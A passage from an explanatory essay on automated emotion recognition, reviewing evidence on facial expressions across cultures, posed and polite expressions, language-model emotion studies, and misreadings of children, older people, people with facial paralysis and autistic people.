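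White and Katsuno warn against turning this into a simple contrast between East and West. The Japanese term *kansei* began as a translation of English "sensibility" and German *Sinnlichkeit*. Kansei researchers have measured stress hormones and skin temperature, much as their Western colleagues do, and several Japanese robots, including SoftBank's Pepper, use models inspired by Ekman. Some kansei researchers present their field as a uniquely Japanese alternative to Western rationality, but White and Katsuno see this as partly cultural politics. A "Japanese mode" for emotion software would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale by assuming that everyone in Japan feels alike.

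Kansei engineering can help make a seat more comfortable, but it was never meant to establish what a stranger is feeling, so it also cannot replace affect recognition.

### Newer datasets and language models

Recent multilingual datasets have better annotators than the datasets De Bruyne criticised, but they use largely the same emotion labels. BRIGHTER, which Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, Nedjma Ousidhoum and colleagues released in 2025, contains texts in 28 languages, many of them previously neglected. Fluent speakers labelled the texts, and could choose several emotions for each text and rate their strength. But the emotions were Ekman's six, with "joy" for happiness, so an emotion that only some of the languages have a word for has no label of its own. CULEMO, another 2025 project, tests whether language models predict the emotions that people in different cultures would feel in a given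 situation. According to *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), it also studies basic emotions.

In an April 2026 study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether models capture how strongly people in different cultures express an emotion. They used an earlier survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who had rated 12 emotions in four everyday situations on a scale from 1 to 6. Latin Americans more strongly expressed emotions that tie people to each other, such as friendly feelings and guilt, while European Americans more strongly expressed emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

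The researchers gave the same survey to six language models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each model answered as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, 190 times per question. For every group, all six rated the emotions that tie people together more highly than other emotions. This matched how Latin Americans answer but not how European Americans do, although the training data presumably included far more text by and about European Americans. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots to be agreeable, which may make the chatbots' answers as Americans unusually warm.

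The models' answers also varied too little. The researchers measured this with the effective number of points on the scale that each group used:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers at point $i$. A group that splits evenly between two points scores 2, and one that splits 90 to 10 scores about 1.4. Americans in the survey scored 4.94 on average, compared with 2.79 for the models' Americans. For Mexico, the figures were 5.26 and 3.30. Raising the models' randomness setting did not reliably bring them closer to people. A model that gets a culture's average right can therefore still be wrong about many of its members.

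These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some are small, so current ones may do better. The survey also covered only three countries, and answering a questionnaire as a Mexican is a different task from labelling a Mexican customer's message. Still, the results suggest that translation may not solve the problem. When the researchers switched the Mexican and Chilean questions from Spanish, the language used in the original survey, to English, all six models matched the Latin American pattern better overall.

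## When the expression is posed, polite or performed

A program may use the right emotion words for a culture, and annotators from that culture, and still be wrong about a particular person because it can only label how a face looks. People smile at bosses, customers and cameras for reasons that have little to do with happiness.

### How often angry people scowl

A scowl's reliability as a sign of anger is the share of angry moments in which people scowl, and its specificity is the share of scowls that come from angry people. Barrett and colleagues count 70% or more on either measure as strong evidence for the usual view of faces, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They adapted these cut-offs from earlier researchers, including Ekman and Keltner, so the standard is not only the critics' own.

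Most of the evidence falls in the weak range or below it. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with averages from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett has said that angry people scowl "less than 30 percent of the time", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, and about 25% of the time, according to its *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Angry people also cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp.

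Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a fuller version of their analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), in which they asked whether each of Ekman's six emotions occurs together with its predicted face. When they included only studies that had used FACS to check for the full expression, they found an average effect size of just 0.13.

Defenders of basic emotion theory read the same data differently. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, argues that the link between emotions and predicted facial signals is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the combined effects from earlier reviews in the field.

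Both sides can be right, because they use different standards. In the earlier version of the analysis, the average correlation between the expected face and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, which is impressive for social psychology but not for labelling one person. If 100 of 200 people are angry and 100 of the 200 are scowling, a correlation of 0.31 means that about 66 of the scowlers are angry and 34 are not.

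Much less is known about specificity, since most studies never reported how often people make the "angry" face when they aren't angry. The available results are discouraging. In recordings that Scherer and colleagues analysed, lowered brows took up more of the footage for sadness, disgust and fear than for anger. People can also produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, when they are not happy, although psychologists long regarded it as a mark of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other made a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

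Fridlund's problem of confirming what a person feels affects all of these figures. Bodily measurements don't solve it, because sweating, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. In most experiments, researchers either rely on what participants report or assume that an insult made them angry. If the insult only mildly annoyed some of them, the experiment will underestimate how often real anger produces a scowl.

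### What 155 actors did with their faces

Actors' work depends on audiences understanding them, so if each emotion has a standard face, actors seem the most likely people to show it. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied 604 photographs of 155 actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given the actors detailed scenes to play. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley. In another, a woman confronts the lover who has rejected her as he comes out of a restaurant with his wife.

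To determine which emotion each scene involved, the researchers recruited 839 people online in the United States. Each person read about 30 scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each scene evoked 13 emotions. Each scene went into the category with the highest median rating, which put 128 scenes under anger, 94 under fear and only two under awe. Three trained coders then recorded the action units in every face by hand, because software had made systematic mistakes with some of them.

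To compare an actor's face with the expected one, the researchers used a match score:

$$m = \frac{2c}{a + b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of action units in the two faces and $c$ is the number they share. One version of the expected angry face has four units: lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. An actor who lowers his brows, tightens his lids and parts his lips shows three units, two of which are expected, so he scores 4/7, or 0.57. The study counts scores from 0.4 up to 0.7 as moderate, so a face can be a moderate match with half of the expected movements missing.

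Even so, the median score reached 0.4 for only four of the 13 emotions: awe (0.63), happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44). The result for awe means little because it comes from two photographs. The actors therefore showed only fear, happiness and surprise with both moderate reliability and moderate specificity. They scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and about half of their scowls came in scenes that were not about anger.

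More intense emotion did not make faces more standard. When Le Mau and colleagues kept only the 444 most intense scenes, reliability stayed about the same and specificity fell. On average, 77% of the faces that matched an expected expression came from scenes about a different emotion, up from 58%. The intense scenes tended to evoke more emotions at once, which may explain the drop in specificity. For example, a woman facing her former lover and his wife could well be angry, humiliated and heartbroken.

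The researchers also used a computer to group the scenes by their ratings on all 13 emotions, without assigning each scene to a single one. They chose the grouping in which actors within a group made the most similar faces. It had 80 groups, and in 34 of them the faces were at least moderately alike. The faces in only one of the 34 resembled the standard face for a single emotion, fear, and those in another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. One group of smiling faces came from scenes of happiness, interest, pride and surprise. Actors therefore seem to make similar faces in similar situations more than in situations that share an emotion word. This part of the evidence is weaker, though, because ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four faces, and a few faces can easily look alike by chance.

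Finally, 842 new people rated the faces alone and 845 rated each face with its scene. Ratings of a face with its scene had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. Viewers used the face but relied more on the scene, except for anger, where the face mattered more.

A defender of basic emotion theory can object that none of these actors needed to feel anything. Schatz asked them to play a whole scene, and an actor who wants an interesting portrait may avoid the obvious face. The emotion labels came from strangers who read the scene and may have understood it differently from the actor. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a measurement of real anger, but its figure for scowling is close to the one from experiments that tried to make people angry.

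The actors' scowls also show how much specificity depends on the setting. About 21% of the scenes were angry, far more than most people meet in a day. If 30% of the angry faces were scowls and half of all scowls were angry, the actors scowled in roughly 8% of the other scenes. Office workers with the same habits who were angry in 20 of every 1,000 moments would scowl in 6 of those 20 and in about 78 of the other 980, so only 7% of their scowls would mean anger.

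### Polite faces

Display rules, the norms about which feelings to show and when, affect even small children. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole in which preschool children expected a reward and received a beautifully wrapped package with something like a pair of broken sunglasses inside. While the adult who gave it to them smiled at them, the children smiled back and said thank you. But they often looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present.

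A classifier given only the face would probably label these children happy. They raised their cheeks as well as their lip corners, so even a program that checks for Duchenne smiles could classify their smiles as genuine. The signs of disappointment were mostly in their posture and words, which a cropped photograph leaves out. Other display rules require people to hide a feeling without showing a different one. A classifier may label someone who keeps a straight face through an insulting meeting "neutral" or "calm".

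Polite smiles, however common, don't refute basic emotion theory, because display rules explain them. But a program can't correct for a display rule without information about which rule applies.

### Smiling for a living

Some employers make a display rule part of the job. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book about flight attendants, who had to be warm, and debt collectors, who often had to be harsh. She distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only their expression, from deep acting, in which they try to feel the emotion itself. A flight attendant might imagine that a rude passenger is afraid of flying and come to feel some sympathy for him.

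A classifier would label both kinds of smile "happy", and it would be partly right about the second. But if a hotel requires its receptionists to smile at every guest, the happy and unhappy ones both smile, so the smile carries no information about happiness. If 40% of the receptionists are happy, then 40% of the smiling ones are happy too.

Comparing workplaces would be misleading. The hotel with the strictest smiling rule would appear to have the happiest staff, and a debt-collection office would appear full of angry people. Within the hotel, the one receptionist whose smile slips might get the only negative label, even if she feels no worse than her colleagues. The Canon subsidiary whose office doors opened when someone smiled had a similar problem, because people will smile to get through a door however they feel.

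### Play, irony and the camera

A father who chases his toddler while pretending to be a bear may lower his brows, show his teeth and growl. The toddler shrieks with wide eyes and an open mouth. A program that classifies each face separately could easily label the father angry and the child frightened. Anyone in the room would know it was a game, because the child keeps coming back to be chased again.

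Irony often depends on a mismatch between what someone says and the situation they are in. If someone standing in a downpour says "lovely weather" with a blank face, a text classifier may label the words "joy" and a face classifier may label the expression "neutral". A program that averages their scores would label the speaker mildly pleased and lose the mismatch that makes the remark ironic.

People who act for a camera cause a different problem, because they often make the expressions that a classifier recognises best. Barrett and colleagues review studies in which students from several countries, including Gabon, Canada, China and India, posed the faces they thought they made when feeling various emotions. Their poses matched the expected faces for anger, fear and surprise with moderate to strong reliability, much higher than for spontaneous expressions. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori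 (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, add that posed expressions are usually more intense than genuine ones and that people recognise them more accurately. The JAFFE and CK+ datasets consist largely of requested poses, and even datasets collected from the web, such as AffectNet and RAF-DB, include posed faces. A classifier trained on these datasets may therefore be most confident when an expression is least sincere.

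Software might learn to tell posed expressions from spontaneous ones. Straulino and colleagues report that the two use different brain pathways and that people control their mouths more easily than the area around their eyes. The timing also differs. In genuine surprise, the eyelids move before the eyebrows. A genuine smile can appear within 0.3 seconds and usually fades after three or four seconds.

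Detecting that an expression is posed would not show what the person feels. According to Straulino and colleagues, people smile to cover anger, fear, tiredness and embarrassment, and some autistic people learn to imitate expected expressions to fit in. A posed expression can also match the person's feelings. Parents exaggerate their smiles so that a baby will notice them, and most of these parents are presumably happy.

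### What faces do reveal

Faces are still informative. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, the intensity of players' positive feelings after winning a point correlated at 0.58 with the intensity of their positive expressions. After lost points, the correlation between negative feelings and negative expressions was 0.64. After won points, each extra step on the scale of reported feeling roughly doubled the odds of a positive expression, whether the players or outside coders judged the expression.

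These correlations are much higher than the 0.31 from the combined studies, probably for three reasons. The tennis researchers compared each player with himself or herself at other moments, so differences in how expressive people are didn't affect the results. They also distinguished only positive from negative, which is easier than telling anger from fear. Finally, tennis players have little reason to hide their frustration out of politeness after a double fault.

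Automatic measurement can also work for broad questions. *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* reports that adverts which produced more smiling, as measured by software, received higher average ratings for joy. They also received higher ratings for surprise, probably because most of the surprises were pleasant. The software could help an advertiser choose between two commercials, but it could not reliably distinguish delighted viewers from those who were merely startled.

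The best defence of affect recognition is that it needn't rely on one photograph of a face. Barrett and colleagues themselves suggest that many weak clues, such as posture, tone of voice, heart rate and surroundings, might together identify an emotion, particularly if researchers study each person separately over time.

But context can also make labels less accurate. Viewers in the study of actors based their ratings of a face largely on the scene, and a program that learned from such viewers would do the same. It might label everyone at a funeral "sad", including a widow who is mostly relieved that her husband's long illness is over. That label would match what most observers expect, but it would be less true of her than one based only on her face.

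### Language models that watch video

Vision-language models, which combine image analysis with a language model, should be better able to use timing and context, since they can process a whole scene and have learned from a huge amount of text about people. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues tested several of them in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (April 2026), using two collections of video clips, MAFW with 11 emotion labels and DFEW with seven. Every emotion had the same number of test clips, so a model could not score well by always choosing common ones. The researchers also shuffled the frames of each clip to see whether the models used the order of events. The table compares two of the models with two specialist classifiers.

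| Program | MAFW | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 44% | 38% | 62% | 53% |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 39% | 34% | 61% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 38% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33% | 33% | 58% | 59% |
| Guessing | 9% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

All four models did far better than guessing. Gemini narrowly beat both specialists on DFEW without special training for the task, although Agarwal and colleagues present the language models as failing to beat the specialists. Shuffling the frames hurt the specialists much more, so the language models seem to have treated each video as an unordered set of images. That is a serious limitation if the order and speed of movements help to distinguish a real expression from a performed one.

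Two models that the researchers tested with more frames improved when they saw five frames per second instead of one, but got worse beyond that. The researchers got better results by asking a model to describe what happened between the frames it had sampled, then giving it those descriptions along with the frames. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, from 0.46 to 0.48 on DFEW. Agarwal and colleagues think the models had been missing micro-expressions, which last less than half a second. The gain shows that something useful happened between the sampled frames, but it may not have been a micro-expression.

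The models were also biased towards common emotions. Gemini's F1 score was 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. Models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never the reverse. Scores were higher for emotions whose names appear more often in English books, with a correlation of 0.79 for Gemini, so the researchers attribute the bias to a shortage of rare emotions in the training data. When they retrained Qwen2.5-VL on equal numbers of examples of each emotion, it improved on the rare ones, which supports their explanation. Common emotions may also be easier to recognise from faces, since a smile is easier to spot than helplessness.

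These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The study also didn't test what voice adds, so it only partly tests the case for combining clues.

A better score on DFEW would not show whether the models can recognize what people feel, because its clips come from films. When an actress weeps over a letter, the correct label is the one annotators chose after watching her, probably "sad", even though she may have been pleased with her performance.

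## Children, older people and neurodivergent people

Most of the actors, students and annotators behind current software are adults. Researchers have seldom recorded whether any of them were neurodivergent, meaning that they think, sense or express themselves differently from most people, as in autism or ADHD. Some researchers have excluded such people on purpose. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga report that the makers of one dataset of body measurements turned away anyone with a mental disorder or a chronic disease. The makers of a brain-wave dataset left out introverts and people with unstable moods because their technology picked up these people's signals less well. These exclusions make a method look better than it is because it isn't tested on the people it fails on.

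### Learning the words

Children learn emotion words slowly and in a fairly regular order. The psychologists Sherri Widen and James Russell asked two- to five-year-olds to name the emotions in faces and stories in their own words. *Let's Talk About Emotions* describes how the children used "happy", "angry" and "sad" first and applied them too broadly. Words for fear, surprise and disgust came later. A three-year-old may therefore call a disgusted face angry.

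One explanation is that children begin with broad distinctions, such as feeling good and feeling bad, and gradually divide them. *Tuning to the Positive* suggests that they learn what a specific expression means partly from what happens next, such as the shouting that follows a scowl. If this explanation is right, the early categories should shrink as the later ones grow. *French-speaking children’s freely produced labels for facial expressions* predicts that this happens between the ages of 5 and 11.

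Children also sort faces differently from adults. In *The representation of emotion knowledge across development*, children from the age of four sorted faces systematically, but by broader divisions than adults. As they got older, they paid more attention to how pleasant a face looked and less to how excited it looked. They sorted things unrelated to emotion much as adults did, so they presumably understood the task. Children and adults largely agree on the broad divisions themselves. In *Developmental differences in perceiving arousal and valence from dynamically unfolding emotional expressions*, their ratings of how pleasant and how excited faces looked were nearly identical.

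These experiments test how children read faces and use words, and both skills may lag behind what children feel. A basic emotion theorist can say that a toddler who spits out spinach is disgusted long before she knows the word. Under Barrett's theory, she may only feel something unpleasant, because she has no concept of disgust yet. The label "disgusted" could therefore be correct for her under the first theory but may not be under the second.

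Asking a child what he felt doesn't settle whether a program labeled his emotion correctly. Suppose a dog barks at a four-year-old, a program labels him "afraid", and he says he was mad. If he uses "mad" for any unpleasant, agitated feeling, his answer doesn't contradict the label. But a test that compared the two words would count "afraid" as an error, and it would have counted "angry" as correct even if he was afraid.

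### Adults' labels for young and old faces

Adults often supply the labels for children's faces. For *The Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set* (2015), LoBue and Thrasher photographed two- to eight-year-olds posing Ekman's six emotions and a neutral face, and 100 untrained adults judged the pictures. A program that does well on such pictures has learned how children's posed expressions look to adults.

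Children's posed expressions may also be poor. *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful facial expressions*, a study that used automatic classifiers, reports that children's ability to produce expressions keeps improving between the ages of 5 and 13, and that 13-year-olds still can't produce all of them perfectly. A program trained on adults will have learned movements that many children haven't mastered. Howard, Zhang and Horvitz (2017), in *Addressing Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms*, got better results on children by combining a commercial service with a second classifier specialised for children's faces. This helps with differences in face shape, but the system still uses the adult list of emotions.

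Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021), in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, tested four commercial systems on pictures of men and women in three age groups. All four were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older adults. The tests took place in 2019 and 2020, so current versions may do better.

Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga suggest that anger and surprise can be harder to detect in older people because they lose muscle tone, develop wrinkles and move their eyebrows less. The standard expressions of both emotions depend on the brows, which go down in anger and up in surprise. A permanent crease between the brows can also look like a slight scowl. Adding older faces to the training data would help a program discount the crease only if the annotators had discounted it too.

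### Faces that move less, or differently

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a person may feel amused and barely smile. It can also make speech more monotone, so adding a voice classifier may not help. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga note that people with depression or schizophrenia also often show less emotion, although their feelings are not always weaker.

In an invented example, a care home films its residents at dinner, and software labels each face once a minute. A man with Parkinson's disease enjoys the company for 40 of the 60 minutes, but his smiles are too small for the software to detect, and it labels him "neutral" for 57 minutes. The woman beside him is bored but smiles politely for half the meal, so she gets 30 "happy" labels. The staff might conclude that he would rather eat in his room. They would be treating "neutral", a reasonable description of his face,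 as a description of his interest in other people.

The program might instead label him "sad" because his mouth droops. He could be sad, since Parkinson's disease can affect mood, but the droop would be poor evidence of it. Comparing his expressions with his own resting face, as Sebe's *Mona Lisa* program was meant to do, would account for the droop, but it could not detect smiles that his muscles never made.

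Facial paralysis can produce worse labels than "neutral". Bell's palsy usually weakens one side of the face, so a person who smiles may raise only one corner of the mouth. Ekman and Friesen identified a similar expression as contempt, which is an emotion category in AffectNet and CK+. A system could therefore give a friendly patient a label that implies he looks down on people.

Some people with facial paralysis compensate by expressing more with their voices and bodies. In *Communicating Without the Face* (2014), Bogart, Tickle-Degnen and Ambady showed viewers videos of people with facial paralysis. The viewers formed less favourable impressions of people with severe paralysis, but this compensation improved those impressions. A program that crops the image to the face discards these vocal and bodily signals.

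Deaf signers use their faces for grammar as well as emotion. In American Sign Language, lowered brows commonly mark a question that asks "who", "where" or "why". A classifier could therefore mislabel a signer as angry when they ask where the bathroom is.

### How autistic expressions differ

Most of the evidence on neurodivergent expression comes from research on autism, a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication, along with focused interests and repetitive behaviour. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* cautions against assuming that what is true of autistic people applies to all neurodivergent people.

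Trevisan (2018), in *Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, combined 39 studies with 684 autistic participants and 674 others. To put their results on one scale, he used Hedges' g:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the autistic and comparison groups, $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups, and $N$ is the total number of participants. The first part is a slight correction for small studies. A negative score means that autistic participants scored lower.

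| What the studies measured | Hedges' g | Autistic participants |
|---|---|---|
| How well expressions suited the social situation | −1.27 | 93 |
| Quality, such as how natural or awkward expressions looked | −1.03 | 213 |
| Accuracy of automatic mimicry | −0.55 | 145 |
| How often or how long people made expressions | −0.38 | 259 |
| Accuracy of requested expressions | −0.33 | 204 |
| Intensity | −0.06 | 152 |
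| Reaction time | 0.09 | 73 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, so there is little support for the common idea that autistic people have weak expressions. Autistic people do seem to make expressions less often, but the groups overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.38 means that about 65% of the comparison group make expressions more often than the average autistic participant, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

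The two largest differences are in how well expressions suited the situation and how natural they looked. Both ratings depend heavily on the observer's idea of normal behaviour. They may still reflect real differences, and the gap in mimicry, which researchers can measure from muscle activity, is also moderate. However, the largest figure relies on small studies, including one of five preschoolers.

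The overall gap was much larger in studies of autistic people with intellectual disabilities (−0.73) than in studies of those with IQs in the normal range (−0.20), and it was smaller in studies of older participants. Spontaneous expressions differed more than requested ones, so a company that tested its program on autistic adults posing for a camera would probably underestimate its errors.

Some of these differences may come from alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, rather than directly from autism. About half of autistic people have severe alexithymia, according to Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015) in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production …*, showed emotional videos to 17 autistic and 17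 non-autistic children and measured their facial expressions with software. The amount of expression was related to alexithymic traits but not to autistic traits. The two groups differed only in how often the software detected a neutral face, according to *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*.

Alexithymia also makes the software harder to check. If someone's face shows little and they struggle to say what they feel, neither their face nor their report is a reliable source for the correct label.

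### Measuring the movements

Observers' ratings can show that autistic expressions look different without showing which movements cause the difference. To identify those movements, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. Participants posed each emotion 16 times in response to sounds and 16 times while saying a sentence. The researchers transferred the movements to one standard computer-generated face to reduce the effect of differences in face shape, and statistically controlled for alexithymia.

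When posing anger, autistic participants lowered their brows less and relied more on their mouths. Their happy expressions differed the most, with smaller smiles and less movement around the eyes and cheeks. For sadness, they tended to raise the upper lip more, and while speaking they pulled down the corners of the mouth less.

A classifier that relies on lowered brows could easily miss this kind of anger. Keating and colleagues point out that some autistic people may smile with little movement around the eyes when they are genuinely happy. A classifier that treats raised cheeks as a sign of real happiness could mislabel such a smile as polite.

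Alexithymia, but not autism itself, predicted angry and happy faces that were harder to tell apart. People with higher levels of alexithymia showed some smiling in their angry faces and some frowning in their happy ones.

The experiment was small and used only posed faces, which may exaggerate the differences. Keating and colleagues cite earlier work in which autistic adults' happy expressions were harder to recognise than other people's when posed, but not when spontaneous. This seems to conflict with Trevisan's finding that spontaneous expressions differ more, but both could be true if autistic people smile spontaneously less often, or at different moments, but their smiles look familiar when they do.

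### Reading autistic faces

Brewer and colleagues tested whether other people can recognise autistic people's facial expressions. They took 486 photographs from videos of 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing Ekman's six emotions. Observers saw each face for 0.8 seconds and chose one of the six emotion words. They recognised 54% of the non-autistic expressions and 51% of the autistic ones. The gap is small, and observers misread nearly half of the faces in both groups even though everyone photographed was trying to show an emotion.

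More surprisingly, autistic observers also recognised autistic faces less well. Brewer and colleagues concluded that autistic people each have their own expressions rather than sharing a different set. A few autistic participants also saw pictures of themselves, and recognised the expression in 63% of these, compared with 50% of pictures of other autistic people. That fits the conclusion, but a few non-autistic participants seemed to have a similar advantage, so it may only mean that people are better at reading their own faces.

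If autistic people had a shared set of expressions, a company might be able to fix its software by training it on a large collection of autistic faces. If their expressions vary from person to person, the software would have to learn each person's separately. Keating and colleagues compare autistic and non-autistic expressions to different languages, but in their study, too, the autistic participants' expressions were more idiosyncratic. On present evidence, adding more autistic faces to a dataset would probably help only somewhat.

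Other studies have had mixed results. Brewer and colleagues describe one in which observers were better at recognising anger in autistic adults than in other people, but worse at recognising happiness. In *Do you feel me?*, a 2024 experiment, non-autistic people followed the changing emotions of autistic storytellers less accurately than those of non-autistic storytellers. Keating and Cook reviewed the field in *Facial expression production and recognition in autism spectrum disorders* and concluded that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty reading each other's expressions.

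### The double empathy problem

Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they have different experiences and expectations. Researchers had long explained such difficulties as a deficit in autistic people. Milton called the mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem, and suggested that it may feel more severe to non-autistic people because they seldom experience it, while autistic people encounter it all the time.

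Milton developed the idea mainly from his own experience and other autistic people's accounts. Many autistic people say they feel more relaxed with other autistic people and welcome directness that non-autistic people may consider rude. *Communication in Autistic Adults* links better rapport to more eye contact between non-autistic people, but to less eye contact between autistic people. Software that treats eye contact as a sign of interest could therefore give low scores to two autistic friends who are getting along well.

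The best-known experimental support came from a study of 72 people playing a version of the game Telephone, in which each person heard a story and repeated it to the next. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster than all-autistic or all-non-autistic chains, which did equally well.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Britain and the United States, using one fictional story and one factual text. They fixed their predictions in advance. The three kinds of chain did not differ significantly in how much information they passed on. The data favoured a model that ignored the type of chain over one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual text. The only hint of a difference, which the researchers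 had not predicted, was that autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones.

The results for rapport were mixed. People passing on a text in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher, on a 500-point scale, than those in mixed chains. But they also rated it 33 points higher than those in autistic chains, which is not what the double empathy idea predicts. People receiving a text rated rapport higher when they knew whether their partner was autistic.

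Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden the effect, because participants also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. That is possible, but the larger study should still count for more than the original. It weakens the claim that mixed pairs communicate badly in general. It equally weakens the older view that autistic people communicate badly, since the autistic chains did about as well as the others. It provides little evidence about reading faces, because people can retell a story accurately without knowing how the other person feels.

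Outside observers don't provide a neutral test either. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) had 102 non-autistic students rate filmed conversations. The students tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably. Those conversations may have gone better, or the students may have judged everyone by their own conventions, as most annotators of emotion datasets presumably do.

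Critics think the theory itself is too vague. *The double empathy problem* (2024), by Livingston and colleagues, argues that researchers have confused the theory with several other ideas. The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?* adds that sharing someone's feelings is different from understanding them, and that research has neglected other differences, such as gender. Defenders have objected to this critique on ethical and philosophical grounds. For affect recognition, the question is narrower: whether non-autistic people misread autistic faces. The evidence that they do is reasonably good, although errors in Brewer's experiment were only slightly more common for autistic faces than for others.

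### Masking

Many autistic people respond to such misunderstandings by masking, also called camouflaging, which means hiding autistic traits or copying expected behaviour to fit in. Someone might rehearse a smile, force herself to make eye contact and keep her hands still during a meeting. A classifier would probably label her "happy" or "calm" even if the effort is exhausting her, and it is likely to give the wrong label a higher confidence score the better she masks.

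*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* links camouflaging to anxiety, depression and suicidality. Anxious people may also be more likely to camouflage, so the link doesn't prove that camouflaging causes them. But software that rewards standard expressions would give people another reason to camouflage, and would then record their camouflaged expressions as evidence that they are fine.

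Masking may also affect experiments. Crompton and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were younger than those in the original study, may have masked more and so communicated more smoothly with non-autistic partners. They didn't measure masking, so this explanation is untested.

### Glasses that name emotions

Some developers use affect recognition to help autistic children read other people's emotions. In a system called Superpower Glass, a child wears glasses with a camera. A program classifies the expression of the person the child is looking at and gives the child a cue that identifies the emotion.

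Voss, Schwartz and colleagues tested the glasses with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 in *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019). All the children continued their usual therapy, and the researchers asked the families of 40 to also use the glasses at home for 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks. Those 40 children improved by about 4.6 points more than the others on a standard scale of everyday social skills. Differences on the three other main measures favoured the glasses but were not statistically significant.

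This is a promising result for a short trial, but it doesn't show that the emotion labels caused the improvement. The scale relies on parents' reports, and the parents knew whether their child had the glasses. The families also spent up to 80 minutes a week on activities that involved looking at each other's faces, which might have helped even if the glasses had shown random words.

Keating and colleagues describe a study with a better comparison. Participants practised making expressions while a program rewarded them for moving the right muscles, and afterwards their emotion recognition had improved more than that of a control group that did a different activity. However, *Posed vs. Genuine Facial Emotion Recognition and Expression in Autism* notes that research on emotion recognition in autism has mostly used photographs of posed faces. Someone can get better at recognising emotions in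 those photographs without understanding a classmate any better.

Other critics object to the aim of these tools. In *Automating Autism* (2020), Os Keyes argued that AI researchers often write about autistic people in dehumanising ways, and that the usual checks for fairness don't detect this harm. Even if emotion-recognition glasses were more accurate, they would still treat non-autistic expressions as correct, and only the autistic child would have to adapt. Brewer and colleagues recommend research into training autistic people to express emotions more recognisably, but also want the people around them to know that autistic expressions vary.

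A developer could reply that the glasses are like a phrasebook, since learning French doesn't imply that one's own language is defective, and a child may badly want to know what other children mean. This is a good defence if the child has chosen that goal. Brosnan and Camilleri (2025), in *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism*, note that autistic people can want different things from support than their families and professionals do, so a parent's enthusiasm doesn't show that the child has chosen it.

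Lessons that teach children to match facial expressions to emotions have to be accurate. Angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and many scowls have nothing to do with anger. A child who learns that a scowl means anger may think his teacher is angry with him when she is only trying to read his handwriting.

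## Which groups receive which labels from current models

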